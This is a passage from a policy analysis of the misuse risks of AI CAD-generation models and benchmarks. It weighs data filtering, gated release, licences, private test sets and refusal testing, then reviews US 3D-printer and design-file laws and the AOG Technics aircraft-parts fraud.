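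A model also learns most of the skills it needs for other parts from harmless families. The team measured how often each version of the model used an operation when the reference program used it. For CadQuery's `hole` operation, the rate was 0% without BenchCAD data, 83% after fine-tuning on everything except the ten families, and 93% after fine-tuning on all 106 families. On families it had never seen, the model with reinforcement learning reached about 61% of the IoU it could have reached with full training.

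A competent engineer could also write a family that BenchCAD leaves out, because each one is a small Python module that defines the part's dimensions, the values they can take and the steps that build it. *Zero-to-CAD* (2026) describes a way to automate this work for a million programs without real CAD data. One prompt has a language model list plausible mechanical parts, and another has it write CadQuery code for them. According to the BenchCAD organisation page, the maintainers have also invited outsiders to contribute families to version 2.0, which has 150. They would need a rule about which contributions to accept, as well as a policy for their own choices.

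Research on language models shows that leaving out data can work well to keep a model ignorant of a subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. Their software first searched each document for suspicious terms. In the milder version of the filter, a small classifier then reviewed some of the documents that contained at least two of these terms. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training and didn't measurably harm the models' other abilities. The models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, whereas a few hundred steps of retraining can usually undo safeguards that developers add after training.

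Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They found that removing individual tokens damaged other abilities less than removing whole documents. Filtering also worked better on larger models, and on the largest it slowed learning about medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would have.

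Both methods need a way to recognise the unwanted material. This is easier with biology texts than with CAD programs, because people can rarely tell from a CAD program whether a bracket is controlled.

Reverse engineering is a more serious problem for filtering, because O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. A person who gives a model a scan of a bracket is supplying information this way. Filtering would therefore be better at stopping a model from recalling a design by name than from copying a part the user already has. O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining filtering with other defences, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, lists training-data screening alongside access controls and monitoring during deployment.

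Leaving part families out of a benchmark has little effect on reproducibility, since every researcher still has the same files. The main drawback is that nobody can use the benchmark to measure how well models design the missing parts. Removing families after release would also make scores from the old and new versions hard to compare.

### Gated downloads

Dataset authors can instead publish everything but check who downloads it. AI4Manufacturing's *w_cad2*, a dataset on Hugging Face, has two sets of exercises based on the same 953,081 CadQuery programs. Applicants must give their name, affiliation and intended use, and the publisher grants access manually. However, the programs come from the CAD-Recode dataset, which was already public, so the gate mainly protects the pictures and questions that AI4Manufacturing added. A gate added to BenchCAD 1.0 now would have the same problem, because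 anyone with a copy may legally share it.

The WMDP benchmark from 2024 is an early example of publishing a test but gating a related dataset. Its biology section consists of public multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is harmless by itself but close to what someone would need to make a biological weapon. Only people who register can access a companion collection of 24,453 documents, which researchers use to make models forget the subject. CAD researchers could similarly publish a modest test and gate the much larger collection that is useful for training. BenchCAD instead provides a single collection for both testing and training.

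*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), a newer proposal from biology, goes further and sorts pathogen data into five levels. Most biological data would be at the lowest level, with no restrictions. For the most sensitive data, approved researchers would run their code on a secure computer system and take away only results that had passed a check. If they trained a model on highly hazardous data, its weights would have to stay on that system too.

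The evidence for this proposal resembles BenchCAD's experiment. Two biological models whose developers had excluded certain viral data did worse on virus-related tasks, and fine-tuning one on the missing kind of data improved its performance. Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict only newly created data, since controls can't withdraw data that is already public. They acknowledge that they would have to revise their levels if models could learn the dangerous abilities from less sensitive data.

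That second problem already exists in CAD, where a model trained on 96 families can partly reconstruct ten others. Restricted access would be appropriate for a new dataset of scans from real military parts, with their tolerances, alloys and machining steps, and export law might well require it anyway. Putting generated springs and gears in a secure computer system would make little sense.

Gating makes results slower to reproduce, and impossible for researchers whose applications fail. Someone also has to answer access requests for years. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, allows gated datasets only if the restriction is necessary for the public good, as with sensitive medical records. The approval process must be quick, open to a large section of the public and guaranteed to last for many years. Any other dataset must be public by the deadline for the final paper, and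 under its hosting guidelines NeurIPS may remove the paper if it isn't. A CAD researcher who wanted to gate a few sensitive part families would have to convince the organisers that the danger was real.

### Licence terms

BenchCAD's data has a Creative Commons licence that requires only attribution, and its evaluation code has the similarly permissive MIT licence. As with CadQuery, stricter terms for a future version wouldn't bind people who use the current one.

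CAD-Recode's licence forbids commercial use, and AI4Manufacturing's dataset inherits that restriction. The restriction isn't well suited to preventing misuse, because it stops an honest company from training a design assistant but allows an amateur to copy a bracket for their own aircraft. A ban on training would be more relevant to open-weight models. Hugging Face describes its CADGenBench inputs as "not a training corpus", but releases them under a licence that requires only attribution, so the description is a request with no clear legal force.

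Even a binding ban would be hard to enforce. The authors would have to discover that someone had trained on their data, and they may have no way to tell if the model stays on a private computer. A smuggler who ignores export law would also ignore a dataset licence. Licence terms mainly restrain universities and companies with lawyers, which are also the users most likely to reproduce published results. If the terms are vague, some of these users may decide not to run the benchmark.

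### Private test sets

Authors can also publish the questions and keep the answers private, as Hugging Face does with CADGenBench. Of its 81 tasks, 49 ask for a solid that matches an engineering drawing and 32 ask for a change to an existing solid. Participants upload one STEP file per task, and a server scores it. Keeping the answers private is meant to make scores trustworthy, but it also withholds the paired questions and answers that someone would want for training a model.

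Authors who want to prevent training on the answers have to withhold the finished shapes as well as the programs, since reinforcement learning needs only the shapes. For generated parts, they would also have to keep the recipes private, since each recipe can produce an unlimited number of new examples. BenchCAD's maintainers plan a harder version, BenchCAD-Pro, with a private test, mainly so that models can't have seen the answers in training.

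Keeping the answers private probably harms reproducibility more than any other option. Outsiders can't check the answers for mistakes or try a different scoring method, and if the organisers switch off the server, nobody can repeat the test. NeurIPS accepts datasets with a private portion, but the public portion has to be the paper's main contribution. The conference suggests that authors also publish test data collected in the same way as the private set, so that others can at least check the method.

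### Ethics statements and risk documentation

Documenting risks doesn't restrict anyone's access, and it makes research easier to reproduce. Many CAD papers still say little about misuse. The ethics statement in *PR-CAD* covers privacy, fairness, energy use and the effect on traditional CAD jobs. The two-sentence statement in *TOOLCAD* (2026) gives only one specific assurance, that the work used no private data. Neither statement mentions that someone might use the system to copy a restricted part.

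Other papers answer a NeurIPS checklist, which asks whether the researchers have safeguards for data or models with a high risk of misuse. *3DID* (2025), which describes a system that designs aerodynamic shapes, answers that the risk of misuse is minimal, without explaining why. *PCBSchemaGen* (2026), which covers AI-generated circuit-board diagrams, reaches a similar conclusion but gives reasons that readers can examine and dispute. The reasons are that the software checks designs against public datasheets and that a board for safety-critical use would still have to pass the usual certification. BenchCAD's statement gives no reasons, but it is more candid than most because it names the copying of regulated parts as a risk.

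Under the same checklist, researchers should consider harm from a system that works as intended, from one that gives wrong results and from deliberate misuse. The *StepCAD* paper reproduces this guidance. The BenchCAD team could have used the flanges as an example of a wrong result and a copied military bracket as an example of misuse. The two need different precautions, because a warning label that might prevent an accident with the flanges would hardly stop a smuggler from copying the bracket.

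Son and colleagues, who tested CAD agents with engineering simulations, are unusually open about dual use. They chose their 50 design briefs from a pool of 466, of which 30 came from a defence category. Under their selection rules, at least one of those 30 should be in the final benchmark. They removed the names of organisations and competitions from the briefs before release, as they note in their statement on responsible use, but this doesn't make a design task less sensitive, and it makes the briefs harder to check against their sources. Each brief does keep a code for its category, so another researcher could easily leave out the defence briefs when training a model.

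Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that every dataset submission must include machine-readable information about the dataset's limitations, biases and intended use. Reviewers will see a flag on any submission without it. NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online form for preparing this information, includes questions about possible misuse and suggests precautions such as restrictive licences, gated release and evaluation-only datasets. It also warns that people "routinely" misuse benchmarks for training.

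The NeurIPS form suggests gated release, but the conference's hosting rules treat it as an exception. The call for papers describes datasets as resources for training and fine-tuning as well as testing, and the conference welcomes training datasets if researchers can show that they improve results. This gives researchers a reason to release a benchmark as training data and demonstrate that it works, as the BenchCAD team did.

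### Testing whether models refuse

Benchmark authors can also help model providers, whom they expect to deal with misuse. BenchCAD would currently score a refusal to write a program the same as a program that crashed, so developers who want a high score have no incentive to let their models refuse. A separate test could reward models for refusing the requests they should refuse and helping with the rest.

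Liu and colleagues, who study models that turn pictures into meshes, consider a user without professional CAD skills who relies on a model to work out an object's shape from one or a few pictures. Even if the object doesn't work straight away, it can help the user if the surfaces that connect to other parts are accurate enough to copy or refine. A CAD benchmark for this scenario should therefore check bolt patterns and mating faces, which have little effect on intersection over union (IoU).

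Researchers could test refusals without using any restricted shapes. Every request could involve the same harmless plate with a 22 mm hole, with only the circumstances changed. In one request, a factory needs to replace a broken machine part, and the model should help. In another, the user says the plate is export-controlled and that a customer in an embargoed country wants the file, so the model should refuse. In a third, the owner of a light aircraft wants to install a copy, and the model should explain that the part needs approval first. This would measure how well models respond to what users tell them, but not whether they can recognise a controlled part from a picture alone.

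Such results would be hard to reproduce exactly, because providers can change a hosted model or its filters. Researchers would have to record the date of each test and publish the models' full answers. Publishing all the requests would let other teams repeat the test, but developers could then train their models to pass it. Researchers could instead publish half of the requests and compare each model's scores on the public and private halves. A model that scored much higher on the public half would probably have been trained on it.

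## Controls on design files, machines and installed parts

Bans on sharing design files, print-blocking features in 3D printers and checks before a mechanic fits a part apply whichever tool produced the design. They can therefore cover a bracket that someone draws by hand in FreeCAD, which safeguards in AI models and datasets cannot. But the newest US laws on files and printers cover only guns, and checks on aircraft parts rely heavily on certificates, which people can forge.

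### Rules on sharing files

A site that hosts 3D designs can reject a file, remove it later or restrict who downloads it. To screen for export-controlled brackets as Thingiverse does for gun designs, a site would first have to recognise the brackets. Removing a file also doesn't affect the copies people already have.

New York made it a crime to share some files for making guns in a budget law that the governor signed on 27 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). It is a misdemeanor to knowingly give "digital firearm manufacturing code" to anyone who doesn't hold both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 265.10*. Possessing such code is also a misdemeanor if the person intends to make an illegal gun with it or to pass it to an unlicensed person in the state.

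People who share code commit no offence if they reasonably believe that the recipient won't use it to break these rules, or if they and the recipient are both outside New York. The first exception would suit an engineer who emails a file to a colleague. Someone who posts the same file for strangers would find it harder to rely on, because they don't know who will download it.

Because the offence must be committed "knowingly", a general-purpose AI provider would probably not be guilty if its model generated a design for a gun part for a New Yorker without anyone at the company noticing. A company that offers a model specifically for designing guns, as Cody Wilson's company does with GatGPT, would have a weaker defence. Civil penalties under US export law, by contrast, don't require intent.

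### Whether a design file is speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, so these laws may depend on whether a design file counts as speech. The leading recent case concerns New Jersey, whose attorney general threatened in July 2018 to sue Wilson's company, Defense Distributed, over its printable gun files. The company took the files off its website and for a few months mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. That November, New Jersey made it a crime to give unlicensed people in the state digital instructions that may be used to program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun parts.

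Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, challenged the state in court. On 12 February 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey and nearby states, ruled against them. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote for the court that the First Amendment can cover computer code but doesn't do so automatically, and that it doesn't cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use.

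To decide which kind a file is, a court has to consider its technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it communicates. A law journal article, *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), describes this as a new five-factor test.

Krause compared code to pilots' charts. Courts have treated such charts as tools, like a compass, but a book about mushrooms as an expression of thoughts. Another appeals court had compared source code to a musical score, which also means little to people without training. Krause rejected that comparison because playing music is always expressive, while code can operate a machine without expressing anything to anyone.

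The Third Circuit did not decide whether gun files, or CAD files in general, are speech, because Defense Distributed had described its files too vaguely for the judges to tell and had turned down a chance to add details. The title of Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier* therefore overstates the ruling. Another publisher with a more detailed complaint could still succeed.

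Under this test, a CadQuery script would probably have a better claim to protection than a mesh of the same part, because people can read the script and engineers publish such scripts to teach one another. But if someone sends or sells the script to a stranger only so that the stranger can run it and print the result, the use looks functional, and the script could be denied the protection it might have in a tutorial.

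Even if design files are protected speech, a ban on them could still be upheld. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, whose territory includes New York, presumed that code shared between programmers is protected. It still upheld a restriction on posting software that unlocked DVDs, because the restriction was aimed at what the software could do. A challenge to New York's file offences would have to overcome that precedent.

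Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to review the Third Circuit's decision, arguing that appeals courts now disagree about when code is speech (Defense Distributed, 2026). New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey*, 2026). By early December the Court had not decided whether to take the case.

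The New Jersey law has had some effect in the meantime. Defense Distributed put its files back online in 2020, but Krause notes that it now screens visitors and excludes people outside the United States, as well as people in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence. A state has more influence over an identifiable publisher like this than over anonymous people who share files.

### Printer laws in New York and California

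New York and California also want the machine itself to check each design. In New York, section 837-aa of the Executive Law sets up a process for writing technical standards (New York State Senate, *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers*, 2026). A companion section will then ban the sale of machines without blocking technology (New York State Senate, *Three-dimensional printers*, 2026). California's law is AB 2047 (final text in GovBuddy, *AB 2047*, 2026).

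| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 27 May 2026 | 26 September 2026 |
| What has to happen first | A working group of experts recommends standards, unless it finds the technology infeasible | The standards body ASTM International publishes a standard showing that the technology is feasible |
| Machines covered | Any machine that adds or removes material to make an object from a digital design file | 3D printers, including industrial ones |
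| Designs to block | Firearms, their major components, unfinished frames and receivers, and machine-gun conversion parts | Firearms and machine-gun conversion devices |
| Exemptions | Buyers with both a gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence, if the attorney general approves | Printers used only for entertainment props; the state can add others |
| Start of sales ban | One year after the state issues rules | One year after the state publishes guidance or regulations |

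New York's working group had to convene within 90 days of the law taking effect, or by about September 2026, but no agency appears to have announced a meeting. The group has another year to make recommendations, and the state then has nine months to issue rules. If each step takes all the time allowed, the sales ban will begin around the middle of 2029. If the group decides that blocking isn't feasible, the state doesn't have to issue any rules unless the group later finds that it is.

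California's ban is less certain. From July 2027 at the latest, the state's Department of Justice must check every three months whether ASTM has published a suitable standard. If it finds one, it has two years to publish its own requirements. A finding in July 2027 could mean a ban as late as July 2030. But if there is no standard by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking, and the ban may never begin. In August, the trade publication Fabbaloo reported in *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* that ASTM had nothing on the subject.

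Earlier versions of AB 2047 would have created a state list of approved printers and made it a crime to disable a blocker in order to make guns, according to the summaries in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026). Legislators removed both provisions, along with a $25,000 penalty. The final text makes it unlawful to sell a printer that doesn't comply, but sets no specific penalty.

New York's attorney general can go to court to stop unlawful sales, and anyone they harm can sue. The state's definition of a 3D printer is unusually broad and would include a computer-controlled milling machine that cuts pump housings from metal. A pump factory buying a new mill would have to get one that checks for guns, while a licensed gunsmith could apply to buy one without the check.

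### How a printer would recognise a gun part

Blocking software would compare each design with a digital library of firearm parts and reject any that are too similar, according to PBS's *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns*. The check would apply equally to designs made by a person, GatGPT or another model, because any CadQuery script has already been run and its shape exported by the time a file reaches the printer.

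Suppose the library contained a harmless part, the 80 × 60 × 10 mm plate with a 22 mm hole. One general method is to measure the distances between many random pairs of points on the surface and count how often each distance occurs. Rotating the plate doesn't change these counts. For example, its longest distance, between opposite corners, is always about 100.5 mm. The software would calculate the counts for each new design and compare them with those in the library.

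If someone widened the hole to 30 mm, the counts would change only slightly, and the software would probably still recognise the plate. But an unrelated mounting plate of about the same size might also match. Developers have to choose how similar two shapes must be before the printer blocks the job. A looser setting catches more altered copies but also blocks more unrelated parts. Practical detectors may use more detailed measurements or machine learning, but developers still have to make this choice.

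There is little public evidence about how often such software makes mistakes. The best detector in Columbia University's benchmark made very few, but the test covered only one type of gun part, while both laws cover many. The detector raised no false alarms on 1,000 ordinary models, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

Even a low false-alarm rate would block many harmless parts. *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026) reports an estimate by the head of a trade association that there are more than three million 3D printers worldwide. If three million printers each made one harmless part a week, a 0.3% false-alarm rate would block 9,000 of those parts weekly, and Columbia's target of 0.01% would block 300. As with filters on AI models, most alarms would be false if few people were printing guns.

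New York may collect gun files and scans of seized guns in a library and share them with printer manufacturers and software developers. The law forbids recipients to pass them on and requires safeguards against unauthorised access, but the library is still a risk because a leak would release a large collection of gun designs at once.

### Arguments for and against printer blocking

Supporters argue that printed guns are untraceable and let people avoid background checks. Lieb cites a US Justice Department report in which the number of homemade crime guns known to federal authorities grew from roughly 1,600 in 2017 to almost 27,500 in 2023. *Leading the Way*, by the gun-safety group Everytown, describes police finding 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in an 18-year-old's bedroom in San Jose. In ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026), Manhattan's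 district attorney, Alvin Bragg, said a block could be "a complete game changer".

The national figures support the claim that homemade guns are a growing problem. But the report doesn't separate printed guns from other homemade ones, so its figures don't show how many guns a printer block could have prevented.

Supporters and critics also disagree about whether the technology is ready. Moms Demand Action's *California Assembly Passes Landmark Bill* says printers could use "existing technology". Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* calls reliable blocking "essentially impossible" because gun parts can take so many shapes. Under both laws, the ban depends on a finding that blocking is feasible.

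Fabbaloo's objection is convincing if the aim is to stop every gun part. A detector that recognised only well-known designs might still stop a beginner who downloads a popular file and tries to print it. It would be much less effective against a skilled designer with a new design, and AI models may make new designs easier to produce.

Fabbaloo's *US Prosecutors Call on Bambu Lab, Creality, and Flashforge* covers a letter in which prosecutors urge the three printer manufacturers to install blocking technology on every machine they sell in the United States, not just in New York. Fabbaloo is less convincing here when it says that desktop printers can't print firearms, only some of the parts. Krause, by contrast, describes Defense Distributed's files as letting anyone with a 3D printer produce a working single-shot plastic pistol.

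The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objects to the whole approach. In *Don’t Repeat NY’s 3D Printing Blunder*, Mir (2026) calls it "surveillance and censorship" that threatens artists, researchers, engineers and hobbyists. Mir warned in July that other states might copy New York's rules before they had taken effect. California's governor signed AB 2047 two months later.

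The amount of surveillance would depend on where the software runs. The design can stay in the building if the printer does the comparison, but a remote service would receive a copy of every part a customer makes. New York's definition of the detection software allows either arrangement. A remote check could be a particular problem for a defence supplier, because sending the drawings of an export-controlled bracket to a server abroad may require a licence.

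The speech objection is probably weaker against printer blocks than against file bans, because people can still read, discuss and publish a design that their printer is set to block. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit also said that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never protected speech. Censorship worries would be stronger if a state later added other objects to the library.

### Why printer rules hardly affect industrial copying

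Neither law requires printers to detect export-controlled aircraft parts or uncertified copies. Even a perfect gun detector would not stop someone from printing a bracket from a fighter aircraft, or an untested bracket for their own light aircraft. The laws try to prevent a domestic version of the first harm, in which people get restricted items they aren't allowed to have, but they don't address the second, unsafe copies of ordinary parts.

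Adding controlled parts to the library would help little, because a printer, like an AI provider that checks shapes, could rarely determine a bracket's legal status from its shape.

The sales bans in New York and California also often don't cover the machines used to copy regulated parts. A factory working for a foreign air force can buy its equipment elsewhere, and the bans don't require anyone to modify a machine they already own. The factory may also cast or forge its parts instead of printing or milling them.

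Export controls on machine tools are more relevant. The Wassenaar Arrangement's dual-use list includes some high-precision machine tools, and a government can block their export to a factory it distrusts. The government then has to assess only the buyer and the machine, not every part the machine will make. These controls can slow the copying of parts that need great precision, but simple parts such as brackets can be made without these machines.

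### Aircraft parts and the AOG Technics fraud

The last chance to stop a bad copy of a safety-certified part usually comes when a company receives or installs it. An airline or repair shop inspects the part and checks that its papers trace it to an approved source. One important paper is the authorised release certificate, in which an approved company certifies that the part is airworthy.

AOG Technics, a British parts dealer, got around this check from January 2019 to July 2023 by selling over 60,000 aircraft engine parts with forged certificates, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*. Most were for the CFM56, the world's most widely used commercial aircraft engine. The company's director, Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, altered genuine certificates on a home computer and invented sales and quality managers to make the business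 look real.

The fraud relied on false papers and did not require copying shapes. Thousands of the parts were second-hand, and their papers misstated their origin and status, according to Aviation Week's *UK Serious Fraud Office Secures Conviction In AOG Technics Case*. A used part with the right dimensions can still be unsafe, because a mechanic who doesn't know its history can't tell how much wear or heat it has been through. Aviation Week's *AOG Technics Fraudster Gets Prison Sentence* (2026) explains that the false records made the parts unairworthy.

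The fraud ended after an airline asked Safran, a French engine manufacturer, whether one of AOG's parts was authentic. Safran recognised the certificate as a fake and told the authorities. British, American and European regulators then issued alerts about everything AOG had sold, and airlines grounded aircraft. The parts had sold for £6.9 million, or about £115 each, but the Serious Fraud Office puts the losses to airlines and manufacturers at more than £39.3 million.

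Zamora Yrala pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025. A London court sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison on 23 February 2026, which appears to be the latest outcome in the case.

Paperwork therefore failed for years to keep out parts with forged certificates, but it worked well once somebody questioned it. One enquiry exposed the forgery, and airlines knew which parts to look for because regulators knew who had sold them. Buyers would probably have discovered the fraud much sooner if they had routinely checked certificates with the named issuers. Digital signatures could make that check almost automatic.

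A CAD-generating model would have been of little use to AOG, which could buy used parts that already had the right shape. It would be more useful to someone copying a part that is hard to find second-hand. An accurate copy is hard to spot by eye, so the buyer would have to depend more on certificates and material tests.

These checks protect companies that want approved parts. They are less effective against an owner who knowingly fits a home-made bracket to a light aircraft, although a mechanic may notice the bracket at the next inspection. They don't stop an air force under sanctions from using copied parts, because it decides for itself which parts to accept.
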